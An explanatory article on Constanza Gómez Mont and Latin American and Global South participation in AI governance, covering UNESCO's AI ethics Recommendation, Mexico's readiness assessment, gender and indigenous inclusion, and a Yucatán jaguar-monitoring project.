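# Constanza Gómez Mont on Latin American and Global South Participation in AI Governance

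## Who Gómez Mont is and the argument for Latin American representation

Constanza Gómez Mont is a social entrepreneur and policy strategist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America. She founded C Minds, a women-led Mexican organisation that designs technology policies and runs pilot projects. She was also a vice-chair of the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the 24 specialists who drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for the UN agency UNESCO. Part of this work has aimed to give people from Latin America and the wider Global South a role in AI governance.

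AI governance means the laws, standards, principles and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, from statutes enforced with fines to voluntary codes written by engineering associations. The Global South means the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. The term refers to economic and political position rather than latitude, so it includes Mexico but not Australia. Scholars define the group slightly differently. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, follow a United Nations list of developing economies. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer the name "Global Majority" and add a history of racial marginalisation to the criteria, so figures from the two works may not cover exactly the same countries.

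### Career

C Minds has operated since 2012, Claudia Del Pozo, who directs one of its labs, told Gozain (2022) in *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI*. The fullest account of Gómez Mont's career is her first-person profile for the World Economic Forum, *Constanza Gomez-Mont*. In it, she credits C Minds with a 2018 white paper that prompted Mexico's national AI strategy, and with co-founding a Mexican coalition on AI and a test site in Jalisco for AI in social policy. At the time of the profile, she was also helping to develop fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative for responsible AI in the region.

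She entered international work partly through engineering ethics, co-founding the Latin America Circle of the Global Initiative run by IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. According to IEEE's *When the activity began*, the initiative's mission is to educate and train everyone who designs autonomous systems to put ethical considerations first.

She also chaired the World Economic Forum's council on AI for Humanity, one of the Forum's expert groups on particular subjects. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists her as a former chair in *Constanza Gómez Mont*. The post is missing from her Forum profile, which may be older.

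Her recent work leans towards climate and biodiversity. According to the World AI Cannes Festival's *Constanza Gomez Mont*, she founded AI for Climate, which promotes new technologies for conservation, and in 2024 co-founded NaturaTech LAC with the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm to speed up conservation in Latin America and the Caribbean. *Constanza Gomez Mont*, from the sustainability publisher illuminem, introduces her as a United Nations climate "Impact Maker" before mentioning AI policy.

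### What Gómez Mont has said in public

Few of her own words on representation are on record. In the Forum profile she writes of "my quest for making the ethical debate on AI more inclusive", and presents the IEEE circle and the UNESCO group as results of it. She also says she is working with a United Nations crime and justice institute, the UK embassy and others to "connect Latin America to international meaningful AI governance processes". She gives no reasons for this aim in the profile and does not explain what would count as meaningful.

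On 8 February 2024 she gave two short talks at the Cannes festival, one on AI for the good of society and a five-minute one on AI for climate and biodiversity. The festival published the titles but no transcript. On 24 April 2024 she sat on an online panel with speakers from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the United Nations Development Programme and the carbon-removal company Carbon Direct. The organisers' summary, in ITIF's *Harnessing AI for Carbon Neutrality* (2024), covers electricity grids, supply chains and emissions, but not who writes the rules for AI, and attributes no statement to her.

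Gómez Mont comes closer to the theme in an article on conservation finance, which the World Economic Forum lists under her name in both Spanish and English. In the English version, *Global Biodiversity Week in Colombia could move the dial on nature financing* (2025), she complains that under 1% of finance reaches the communities who protect ecosystems. She wants "those who live in biodiversity-rich territories" to "define the frameworks meant to protect them". Applied to AI, this would be very nearly the case for representation, but she does not make that connection herself.

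Searches in both languages found no interview, talk or article in which Gómez Mont argues at length for Latin American representation in AI governance. The views in the 2022 interview about C Minds are those of Del Pozo, the interviewee.

### The argument in four steps

What follows is therefore a reconstruction from her stated aim and her career. The wording is not hers.

1. AI systems affect people in Latin America.
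2. People elsewhere write most of the rules for those systems.
3. Rule-makers who leave out the people affected miss local harms and needs.
4. So people from the region should help to write the rules.

Others in and around the region have made much the same case. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, complains that debates on AI rules move fast, have agendas that are not always clear, and have generally not given enough room to civil society or Latin American countries. The interviewers in Apolitical's *Inclusive AI*, introducing the Mexican specialist Jimena Viveros, object to frameworks that assume one design will suit Mexico, Zimbabwe and Vanuatu. Andrade (2020), writing for Facebook in *Promoting AI ethics research in Latin America and the Caribbean*, also argued that a handful of countries dominated proposals for governing AI, and announced eight papers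 and a handbook from 19 regional researchers whose work the company had supported. Facebook's endorsement is weak evidence, because the rules would bind the company and it has its own interest in who writes them.

The steps above do not fully support the conclusion. If distant rule-makers miss local harms, they could commission field research, consult people in the region, or leave each country to adapt a general text. Someone who defends seats at the drafting table on these grounds has to show that they work better than those alternatives. Another defense is that people have a claim to a say in rules that will govern them, even if outsiders would have drafted the same text. The biodiversity article is closer to this second defense. Gómez Mont's remarks on AI do not make clear which one she has in mind, and the evidence below is relevant mainly to the first, practical defense.

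AI clearly affects people in the region. In TecScience's *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are*, Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, described police software that predicts who will commit crimes and ends up criminalising young people, and systems for preventing teenage pregnancy that serve to police women's bodies. She placed such cases in Argentina and Brazil. Del Pozo described companies that offer free health services in rural communities and sell the users' data without their knowledge. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI governance* reports that Bianca Kremer, a Brazilian law professor, told a panel that 90.5% of the people whom police in Brazil arrest through facial recognition are black or brown. This figure shows whom the technology affects most, but one would need the same share for arrests that police make without the software to show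 that it makes the disparity worse.

### Who writes the rules

The classic evidence for the claim that the rules come from elsewhere is a count by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*. They gathered 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, from governments, companies, universities and associations, and sorted them by the issuer's country. The United States had 20, the European Union and its member states 19, and the United Kingdom 14, together 63% of the total. Japan had four and India one. African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations.

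Two features of the count make the exclusion look slightly more complete than it was. The titles in the table are all in English, French or Italian, so the search may have missed guidelines published only in Spanish or Portuguese. Mexico's 2018 white paper is also absent. The table also classes documents from international bodies, including IEEE, as "international", so a tally by country doesn't reflect the Latin Americans who helped draft them, which is the kind of work Gómez Mont was doing. Still, no plausible number of missed documents would overturn that ratio.

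Ricaurte's recollection of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of governments and experts, is consistent with this. She joined in 2020 and recalls that Mexico was then the only member from the Global South, with Brazil and Argentina joining later. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024) confirms that Mexico's government nominated experts for terms beginning in 2020. However, India appears to have been a founding member too. Her recollection is probably right for Latin America, the region she goes on to discuss, and her complaint about who sets the agenda holds even if the Global South had two members rather than one.

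Much has changed since then. Adams and colleagues reviewed government frameworks in 135 countries, using evidence up to September 2025. They counted each time a country had newly covered one of the index's topics, such as children's rights or transparency, since the first edition in 2024. Countries of the Global South accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases. Taken alone, that figure would refute the claim that the rules come from outside the Global South.

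It makes the South look stronger, though, because the sample includes far more Southern countries. The average Southern country went from 2.5 topics to 4.7 and the average Northern one from 8.2 to 11.1, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Southern frameworks are also more often non-binding (78% of cases, against 42% in the North). Subtracting the 2019 figures from these would not give a trend, because Jobin and colleagues counted documents, many of them from private companies, while Adams and colleagues counted topics that governments cover.

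A country can write its own national AI framework and still take its main choices from rules written elsewhere. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", in which governments outside the European Union conform to its standards. They also argue that the EU's AI Act and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have become more influential even though most Global Majority countries had no part in them.

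The record in international negotiations is more mixed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that five of the eleven states that negotiated one AI treaty were Latin American. The other six were high-income OECD members, and none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. These eleven closely resemble the non-member states that joined the Council of Europe's 46 members in drafting its 2024 convention on AI. If those are the eleven, Latin American states were five of nearly sixty at the negotiations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

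So the claim needs rewording for 2026. Southern governments now write many rules for their own territory, and several Latin American states have taken part in at least one treaty negotiation. But binding rules, and rules that spread to other countries, still come mostly from the North. Latin America is better placed here than Africa, and treating the "Global South" as a bloc tends to hide that difference.

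### Whether it matters who the authors are

A sceptic might accept these numbers but argue that the nationality of those who write ethical principles for AI matters little, because the principles look much the same wherever they come from. Jobin and colleagues provide the best support for this. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents they reviewed, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

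But none of the documents came from an African or South American country, so their agreement cannot show that those regions agree. The agreement is also shallow, because the same researchers found that the documents diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to carry them out. Sustainability and solidarity were near the bottom of the list, appearing in 14 and six documents respectively.

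The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives some idea of what changes when a region drafts its own policy. As Okolo and Raji explain, the European Union's law sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African strategy, which drew on dozens of experts from the continent, sorts risks by kind: to the environment, from the systems themselves (such as bias), to social structures such as employment, and to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect these to Africa's experience of mining and oil spills caused largely by Northern companies. Ricaurte says Latin America is failing to discuss lithium and water seriously.

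This is decent evidence that authors from a region notice different things. It is weaker evidence that their rules protect people better, since the African strategy is non-binding guidance. The sceptic can also point out that the strategy shares some of its language with the European law. Neglect of the environment is not unique to the North either, since Adams and colleagues found that only 27% of all the countries they studied had a framework on AI's environmental effects. Even C Minds does not always criticise foreign rules on regional grounds. In 2022, Del Pozo called the European Union's proposed law an excellent first approach and relayed two criticisms that did not depend on a Latin American perspective, that risk is hard to anticipate and that a ban on opaque algorithms would go too far.

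Local knowledge seems hardest to replace in finding out what a system does once it is running. Eticas, which audits algorithms, counted very few publicly documented independent audits of AI systems across the Global South in ten years, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). Over the last five of those years, AI moved from pilot projects into public infrastructure. Eticas would gain from more demand for audits, and its count excludes unpublished ones. Even so, where few people check for harms, drafters in another country have little to read about them and can learn from somebody who has seen the systems at work.

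### Who speaks for a region

If Latin Americans should take part in AI governance, the next question is which ones. A few invited experts cannot speak for a region that, by Ricaurte's own account, has widely varying national policies and no shared vision of AI. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, contrasts governance work led by Global South scholars and practitioners with a discourse of "inclusive" governance led by Northern institutions. On that view, Northern institutions can invite Latin Americans and still control the agenda and the choice of participants.

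Gómez Mont's career raises this worry. She writes that she was "selected" for the UNESCO group, and nobody in the region voted for her. New America's *Constanza Gomez Mont* lists Microsoft, Meta, Google, Huawei, the United Nations and the Inter-American Development Bank among the organisations she has advised or partnered with. None of this shows that a company shaped her positions, but it does mean that her standing rests on expertise and connections rather than a mandate from a rural community in Oaxaca.

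The objection weakens the democratic version of the argument more than the practical one. An expert without a mandate can still correctly warn a drafting group that a clause will fail in a country with weak regulators, but cannot consent on anyone's behalf. No statement has turned up in which Gómez Mont says how representatives should be chosen.

*Global Goals, Local Realities*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a global advisory group that would include indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and people with disabilities. Regional and thematic networks would choose its members through an open selection. Latin American civil society groups and universities took a more direct approach before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, endorsing a common position, *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026). Its signatories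 chose themselves, but they answer to more people than a single appointee does. Both methods depend on organisations that already have some involvement in policy at home, and Adams and colleagues found working mechanisms for civil society to take part in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries.

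## The UNESCO Recommendation and its adaptation to national conditions

Gómez Mont served on the group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO published the drafts, so readers can check roughly what a member of such a group can achieve. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021. It contains four values (including human dignity), ten principles (including transparency and human oversight) and eleven policy areas. It is not binding, so each state decides how to apply it at home, which has been the harder part in Mexico.

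### How experts and governments wrote it

UNESCO's director-general appointed the 24 members of the Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the members elected Gómez Mont as one of four vice-chairs, under Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair. She was not among the six members who coordinated the working groups in the first weeks.

Because of the pandemic, the expert group worked online. It finished a first version in May after six weeks, and UNESCO opened it to consultation from late June to early August. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online consultation drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings more than 500 participants, and citizens' workshops about 500 more. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts started on the feedback in mid-August and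 completed a revised draft on 7 September, which is a short time for so many comments. The totals do not show how many comments came from the Global South.

Governments then took over. Forty-eight states sent written comments, UNESCO's staff worked them into the text in early 2021, and delegates negotiated it in April and June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) puts attendance at 102 member states, a little over half the membership. The April session got through only a small part of the text, so delegates spent another 12 days on more than 300 amendments. A Mexican government delegate, José Cruz Pineda Castillo, was a vice-chair of the meeting, so Mexicans held senior posts in both phases. The United States, then outside UNESCO, attended as an observer.

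UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives its adoption date as 23 November 2021, but UNESCO's page about the process gives 24 November.

The drafts are collective texts that do not record who proposed each clause, so none of the wording can be credited to Gómez Mont. The rapporteur often named the states behind a proposal but did not mention her. Neither the drafts nor the rapporteur's account contains a remark by her on how countries should put the principles into practice.

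### Poorer countries in three drafts

The Recommendation's treatment of low- and middle-income countries changed considerably between UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which the experts finished in May, and the text that states adopted.

| Matter | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of underrepresented countries | Regions by name, including "Latin America and the Caribbean" | Least developed, landlocked and small island states | Same as September |
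| Duty of the most advanced countries to the least advanced | None | "obligation of solidarity" | "responsibility of solidarity" |
| International legal framework | States "should consider" one | States "should develop and implement" one, with special attention to poorer countries | No such clause in the chapter on cooperation |
| Market power | General clause against monopolies | Poorer countries more open to "exploitation by large technology companies" | Poorer countries more open to "abuses of market dominance" |
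| Readiness assessment | None | For "Member States" | For "interested Member States" |

After the consultation, the experts themselves revised the text between May and September, and most of their changes favoured poorer countries. They introduced the duty of solidarity and the readiness assessment, and strengthened the clause on a legal framework. They also added that poorer countries "have their own capacity" to the preamble, which had previously presented them only as overlooked by others.

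One revision was less helpful to Latin America. It replaced the list of regions with three groups of countries, none of which includes Mexico, Brazil or Argentina. These three still count as middle-income countries, but several clauses now single out the new groups for particular attention. The experts may simply have switched to standard United Nations categories. Still, the text no longer mentioned Latin America by name, even though the region had complained of exclusion and one of its specialists was a vice-chair at the time.

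Between September and adoption, most of the changes weakened the wording. "Obligation" became "responsibility", the reference to a legal framework was removed, and the sentence about exploitation no longer mentioned large technology companies. The rapporteur did not record who asked for these particular changes. Experts could influence the draft, but governments could later soften it, so a country that wants to keep a clause also needs delegates who will defend it.

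Governments kept the clause closest to Gómez Mont's stated aim. In May the experts wrote that states should ensure the active participation of all countries, especially poorer ones, in international discussions on AI, for instance by providing funds or ensuring equal regional participation. In September they added that states should make it easier for people from those countries to travel to such meetings. Governments kept this addition, as well as a change to the clause on research networks, which now aims at the "participation and leadership" of researchers from poorer countries rather than only their greater "participation". These provisions don't specify who pays, but they put the case for inclusion into a text that almost every government has approved.

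Governments also accepted a new clause under which developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they sell to countries that have none. This could protect people where regulators are weak, but the rules would come from abroad, which is awkward for anyone who wants the importing countries to write their own.

The Global South's influence on the text went beyond clauses about need. The adopted paragraph on human interconnectedness describes each human as part of "a greater whole, which thrives when all its constituent parts" are able to thrive. When the United Kingdom asked during the negotiations where the paragraph had come from, UNESCO's rapporteur traced it to Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The rapporteur did not trace any paragraph to Latin American thought. The interconnectedness paragraph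 is better evidence that authorship matters than any count of seats, because drafters who knew only European ethics would have been unlikely to write it.

### A principle, its interpretation and the capacity to apply it

After agreeing on a text, each country still has to interpret the principles for local conditions, and it needs the means to apply them.

Under the UNESCO Recommendation's transparency provisions, people should know when an algorithm informs a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. Few governments would object to this in principle, but they first have to interpret what counts as informing somebody. Mexico recognises 68 indigenous languages, and in 2022 about a fifth of its population aged six and over did not use the internet, so a notice in Spanish on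 a website would miss many of the people it was for. Governments also need the capacity to comply, including money, staff and legal powers, because a public body has to send the notice and an official has to be able to reverse the decision.

Under the Recommendation, states should take account of local custom and religion when interpreting its provisions, but human rights are universal and come first. Iran and Russia tried to remove the precedence of human rights from the Recommendation's paragraph on this point, but the other delegates refused. On a natural reading, a government may adapt the form of a notice to local custom but may not cite custom as a reason to keep some group uninformed.

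People with local knowledge are most useful at the interpretation stage. They can tell a ministry that the website will not work, but the ministry still needs money for the alternative. The readiness assessment mainly identifies what a country lacks. In Mexico it covered law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure.

### Mexico's readiness assessment

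The request came from the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), an alliance launched in the Senate in April 2023 to influence AI policy. Senator Alejandra Lagunes played a leading part in it. UNESCO gave the alliance technical support from June 2023, and the Mexican organisation Centro-i ran the exercise under Elena Estavillo. They issued an open call and held 18 round tables on six themes with legislators, federal and state officials, autonomous regulators, academics, companies and civil society groups. More than 250 people and organisations contributed.

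The resulting assessment, UNESCO's *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), identifies the main gap as the lack of a national AI strategy and of clearly assigned responsibilities among authorities. The government did have a National Digital Strategy for 2021 to 2024, but it dealt largely with austerity and the use of computer equipment in federal offices, and did not cover AI. By a 2022 count, 20 of the 32 states had no digital policy of their own.

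Two indices in the assessment make Mexico's decline look dramatic. In the 2023 Latin American AI index, Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a regional average of 33.68. Much of that low score reflects the lack of a national strategy, which was already the main finding, so it adds little confirmation. The Government AI Readiness Index is more informative because it covers several years. Mexico ranked 22nd of 35 countries in 2017, and by 2023 all 13 countries below it had overtaken it. Oxford Insights, the consultancy that compiles this index, had worked with C Minds on the 2018 study meant to prepare a Mexican strategy.

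That study complicates the claim in Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile that C Minds' white paper prompted a national strategy. According to UNESCO, the 2018 work led to a list of policy recommendations. A national coalition, IA2030.mx, then drew up an agenda with more than 400 people, but the early momentum faded and no strategy was in force by 2024. The two accounts are compatible if the profile uses "strategy" to mean the 2018 initiative rather than a lasting policy.

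This history is a problem for the practical argument for representation. Mexicans had written proposals in 2018, and hundreds had contributed to an agenda. Five years later, another 250 participants discussed many of the same issues. Mexico had enough local expertise and consultation, but its federal government did not adopt the results.

The assessment also found strengths. Mexico's law on access to public information ranked second among 138 countries, and its constitution and data protection laws already covered parts of what an AI law would need. In practice, however, open government was still largely unrealised, and poor people had trouble accessing justice.

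Under the 24 main recommendations, Mexico should first map the organisations involved in AI and how they affect one another, then work out which existing laws apply and which need changing. It should then compare possible institutions before choosing one, and only then issue a strategy. The options included a new autonomous agency, a commission of several ministries, and a larger role for the telecommunications regulator, the IFT. This caution makes sense, since legislators had introduced a series of AI bills in 2023 and, according to the assessment, merely inserting the term "artificial intelligence" into existing laws guarantees no improvement. However, the list sets no deadlines or funding amounts, so a government could easily accept it and then ignore it.

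Six of the 24 recommendations concern cybersecurity, more than any other subject. Another is to consider adopting the European model of banning AI systems that pose high risks to human rights. So a process meant to adapt a global text to Mexican conditions turned to European law on one of its most important points. Borrowing a foreign rule is compatible with representation if Mexicans examine the rule and decide it suits them, but this example suggests that local drafting will often produce less distinctive rules than its advocates expect.

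Part of the assessment is now out of date. It relied heavily on two autonomous bodies, the IFT and the data protection and transparency institute, INAI. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished both and moved their work to bodies under the executive. The favourable findings on data protection therefore need checking again, and at least one of the institutional options no longer exists. The finding on the missing strategy also describes 2024 and may not hold for Mexican policy in 2026.

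### The objection that the text is voluntary

Sceptics can find plenty of support for the view that a non-binding text changes little. States apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that Russia proposed. Several delegations thought the phrase unnecessary because everyone already understood that the text was voluntary, but they accepted it. Mexico approved the Recommendation in 2021 and in 2024 still had no instrument to guide the ethical adoption of AI.

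The international record to September 2025 is not much more encouraging. Most of the countries that Adams and colleagues reviewed lacked a framework for assessing the environmental impact of AI, and most lacked working mechanisms for involving civil society in governing it, although the Recommendation includes commitments to do both. If the Recommendation had strongly influenced governments over four years, more of them should have had both.

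However, the lack of legal force also helped keep the wording strong. Russia and Iran wanted to tie the clause on open data to domestic legislation. Most delegations refused, partly because a non-binding text already left each country's laws intact. The same reasoning helped protect the clause on the role of companies. A treaty on the same issues would probably have been weaker or attracted fewer states. Far fewer states took part in drafting the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, and without UNESCO's text, most of the Global South would in practice have had no common text.

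Defenders of the Recommendation also say that it gives states a common standard and a method. Mexico's experience partly supports this. ANIA had no authority over federal ministries, but it could appeal to principles that the government had approved and get a ready-made procedure from UNESCO. That was enough to bring regulators, companies and campaigners together and publish a detailed diagnosis, but not to make the executive act on it.

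It is hard to tell whether the method changes policy more widely. The average Southern country nearly doubled its coverage of the topics in Adams and colleagues' index between the two editions. UNESCO's work may have contributed, but so may the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in the same period, and the spread of chatbots, which gave every government a reason to write rules. Comparing countries with and without a readiness assessment would help, but the results would be hard to interpret because UNESCO works only with "interested" states, and a government that asks for an assessment may already intend to legislate.

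Who requests an assessment probably matters a good deal. In Mexico, an alliance based in the Senate requested it, but most of the work would fall to the executive, and the assessment lists getting firm support from the federal administration among the main challenges. The ministry that has to carry out the recommendations would at least have found them harder to disown if it had commissioned them.

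## Women and indigenous communities in decisions about AI

More than 250 people and organisations contributed to Mexico's readiness assessment, but taking part gave them no power over what the federal government did next. "Inclusion" can mean at least four things, which differ a good deal in how much power they give. With speech-recognition software for an indigenous language, for example, the speakers may be present in the data because developers trained the software on recordings of them. The developers may consult the speakers before deciding what to build. The speakers may be able to refuse, and so keep the recordings out of the software. Or they may share control and, for as long as the software is in use, help decide its purpose, who may have the recordings and where any money goes.

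Gómez Mont does not use this scale. Her fullest remarks on women and underrepresented groups come from a panel in late 2021, shortly after states adopted the UNESCO Recommendation. The only record is the live captions, published as the Internet Governance Forum's *Ensuring diversity in the AI world* (2021). They contain obvious errors, so her exact wording is sometimes uncertain.

### Gómez Mont on gender

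Gómez Mont told the panel that other ethical documents usually cover gender under bias and discrimination, and that she loved the Recommendation for giving it its own section. She saw biased code as only part of the problem, and also talked about women who cannot get credit, employers who offer no parental leave, the lack of safe childcare, and sexism that drives women out of technical jobs. She therefore wanted action plans specifically for gender, with training and economic incentives designed for women.

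She added that "gender is not one thing" and argued that a narrow view of it leads to narrow actions. A plan that treats women as a single group will miss women with disabilities and women from minorities.

Most of these proposals would bring women into the AI workforce and keep them there, which could eventually give some of them partial control over what companies build. Gómez Mont distinguished diversity, meaning representation, from inclusion, meaning respect for the groups represented, but neither amounts to the power to decide. She came closer to discussing that power when the moderator asked about civil society, which she said "has to have a seat at the table" because action would otherwise be neither lasting nor deep. This is a practical argument that participation makes policy work better. She also called for rethinking the power structures behind these processes, but did not discuss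 whether women should be able to refuse an AI system.

Another panellist, Sony's head of AI ethics Alice Xiang, pointed out that anyone included in a decision represents only a small share of the people affected. Organisers who forget this will think their process was sounder than it was. Gómez Mont's point about the diversity among women raises the same concern, since a female executive in Mexico City has no special knowledge of what a Maya farmer needs.

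### The gender chapter and Women4Ethical AI

The panel's moderator, Gabriela Ramos, was the UNESCO official responsible for the Recommendation. She said that she and Gómez Mont had worked together on how far it took gender into account. This is the closest thing to evidence that Gómez Mont personally influenced the text, although Ramos did not credit her with any particular clause.

Under the gender chapter, states should include a gender action plan in their digital policies and set aside public money for schemes that help women. They should keep stereotypes out of AI systems and correct any that appear. They should also aim for gender balance in research teams, senior management and boards, and direct public funds to companies and programmes with clear gender representation. The chapter sets no quotas or deadlines.

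Of the four meanings of inclusion, the chapter best covers data and women's share of control inside companies and laboratories, but it says little about refusal. Other parts of the UNESCO text say that people should be able to erase their personal data and refuse to deal with a machine that imitates a human, but these are general rights for individuals.

Refusal matters because some of the worst harms come from uses of AI that the victims never agreed to. *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (Carmo, 2026) reports a UN Women survey of female human rights defenders, activists and journalists. Nearly a quarter had experienced online violence involving AI, and 6% said somebody had targeted them with deepfakes or manipulated images. Women in these occupations are unusually exposed, so the rates for women in general are probably lower. More women on company boards might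 reduce such abuse over time, but a woman who finds a fake image of herself online needs a quick way to get it taken down.

UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in April 2023 to help implement the chapter. According to UNESCO, the platform brought together 17 female experts from universities, civil society, companies and regulators to support governments and companies, share research and contribute to a collection of good practices. Its members can advise governments but cannot require them to follow the advice. Gómez Mont writes in her World Economic Forum profile that she was selected for the steering committee, but she does not describe her work there. No statement by her about the platform was found.

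The platform's outlook study on AI and gender (UNESCO, 2024) reviewed evidence on women's participation in AI, the treatment of gender in AI policy, and AI's effects on gender equality. The IEAI, a Munich institute whose director worked on the study, reports in *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference* that the case studies covered healthcare, employment, stereotypes in generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence. The study ended with nine recommendations.

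The study's main policy finding was that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and that those that had often did so superficially, according to GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*. It also found that a lack of data broken down by gender makes the problem hard to measure. These findings are collective and cannot be attributed to Gómez Mont personally.

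UNESCO's summary of the study gives no figures, but UN Women has since published some. Of 138 countries, 24 mentioned gender in a national AI strategy and 18 included substantive measures. Carmo repeated this count in June 2026, but Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* traces it to a study published in 2025. Governments have been adding AI policies quickly, so the number that mention gender may be higher now, though even twice as many would still be a minority of the 138.

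The figures on employment are harder to compare. In 2023 UNESCO put women at 12% of AI researchers and 20% of technical staff in machine-learning companies. UN Women's *Innovation and Technology* gives 16% of AI research roles and 30% of AI professionals. The increase in research could be real or reflect different definitions. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) provides better evidence of progress because it uses LinkedIn data for the whole period from 2018 to 2025. It finds that the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies. The data exclude people without a LinkedIn profile, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. So women's presence in the AI workforce is growing, but they remain scarce in research, where men make many of the choices about future systems.

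### Gómez Mont on the communities that protect nature

Many indigenous peoples have territories and assemblies that can accept or reject a technology on their behalf. This makes collective refusal a more realistic demand for them than for women as a group, who have no such assembly.

On the 2021 panel, Gómez Mont discussed indigenous peoples mainly in connection with language. She believed that only about 350 of the world's roughly 6,000 languages were represented online, and she praised young Mexicans who were helping indigenous groups translate applications. Her remarks support including indigenous peoples in the data and giving them access to digital tools, but she did not say who should control recordings of a language.

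Her October 2025 article for the World Economic Forum is more ambitious, but it is about nature finance. She mentions AI only briefly, when describing a venture capital firm's interests.

Gómez Mont claims that less than 1% of financing reaches the communities who protect nature, but she gives no source and does not say which financing she means. It could be climate aid, private investment in nature or something else. Her general point does not depend on the exact number. But even a very low share would not show that communities should set the rules, since funders could give them ten times as much and still make every decision themselves.

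Gómez Mont wants people in biodiverse territories to "define" the frameworks, which, taken literally, would give them at least shared control. The CEIBA Council, launched around a summit in Cali, is meant to develop "multicultural and multisector governance" for biodiversity innovation and to raise money. Indigenous leaders were to take part in the summit alongside policymakers, scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. But she does not say how many of the council's seats would go to indigenous people, who would choose them or whether they could block a project. Ranchers and townspeople also live in biodiverse territories, and their interests may conflict with those of indigenous communities.

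Gómez Mont also has a stake in the initiative. She co-founded NaturaTech LAC, which was a partner in the Cali events, and illuminem lists her as its director.

### A test case: cameras and microphones in a forest

Suppose a conservation organisation wants to put cameras and microphones in a forest that belongs to an indigenous community. AI software will recognise jaguars in the pictures and birds by their calls. The equipment will also record people who walk past, and the results will show where rare animals live.

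C Minds has run a similar project since 2022 in and around the Dzilam de Bravo reserve in Yucatán, with the state government, Huawei and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The Maya communities' territories overlap with a state reserve there, so the legal position differs from that of a forest the community owns. Cervera (2026), who coordinates the project at C Minds, describes it in *From data to impact*. Software has analysed more than 100,000 images and 600,000 sound recordings, and the number of individual jaguars identified rose from three in the first year to 16 by the fourth. Some of that increase may come from better coverage, since the project began with 15 cameras and 30 microphones and Tech4Nature later counted 26 cameras and 60 microphones.

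The community helped plan and carry out the project. According to PANORAMA's *Harnessing the power of AI and community centered approaches to monitor Jaguars*, local leaders selected the monitoring sites, and a local team installed the devices. The Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025) calls the project "co-led with Indigenous and youth communities". These descriptions come from C Minds and its partners, not from Gómez Mont herself.

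Under the UNESCO Recommendation, indigenous communities should participate throughout the life cycle of environmental AI systems. But the provisions on indigenous peoples contain no procedure for collective consent, so a community can participate in a project that it had no power to refuse. The rules on informed consent concern individuals and their personal data. A villager might use them to object to a photograph of herself, but they would not help her object to a map of where jaguars live in the forest.

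Two general passages in the Recommendation are more favourable to refusing AI. One states that the Recommendation is meant to give societies a basis to "accept or reject" AI, and the other, in the preamble, expresses respect for people who do not want to take part in every technological development. Neither passage specifies who decides for a community. In the Yucatán case, choosing the camera sites gave local leaders real influence, but neither Cervera nor PANORAMA explains how the communities agreed to have the cameras.

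The Recommendation supports indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data", though only "where relevant". It also promotes open data and encourages companies to share what they collect. These aims can conflict. Researchers need shared data to follow jaguars across borders, but exact locations would also help poachers, and PANORAMA describes the Yucatán Peninsula as a hotspot for illegal jaguar hunting. The project's platform, BioScanner, is open-access, and the partners share data with Huawei and a local university. Neither Cervera nor PANORAMA states who owns the project's recordings or who decides which details to withhold.

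If a community took down the cameras, copies of the recordings would remain on other people's servers, along with any software trained on them. A useful right to stop the project therefore has to cover storage and reuse too. The Yucatán accounts mention no such right, though the partners may well have an unpublished agreement. Because Cervera presents the project as a model for other places, anyone copying it would need to know the terms.

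### A seat on a council and control of the data

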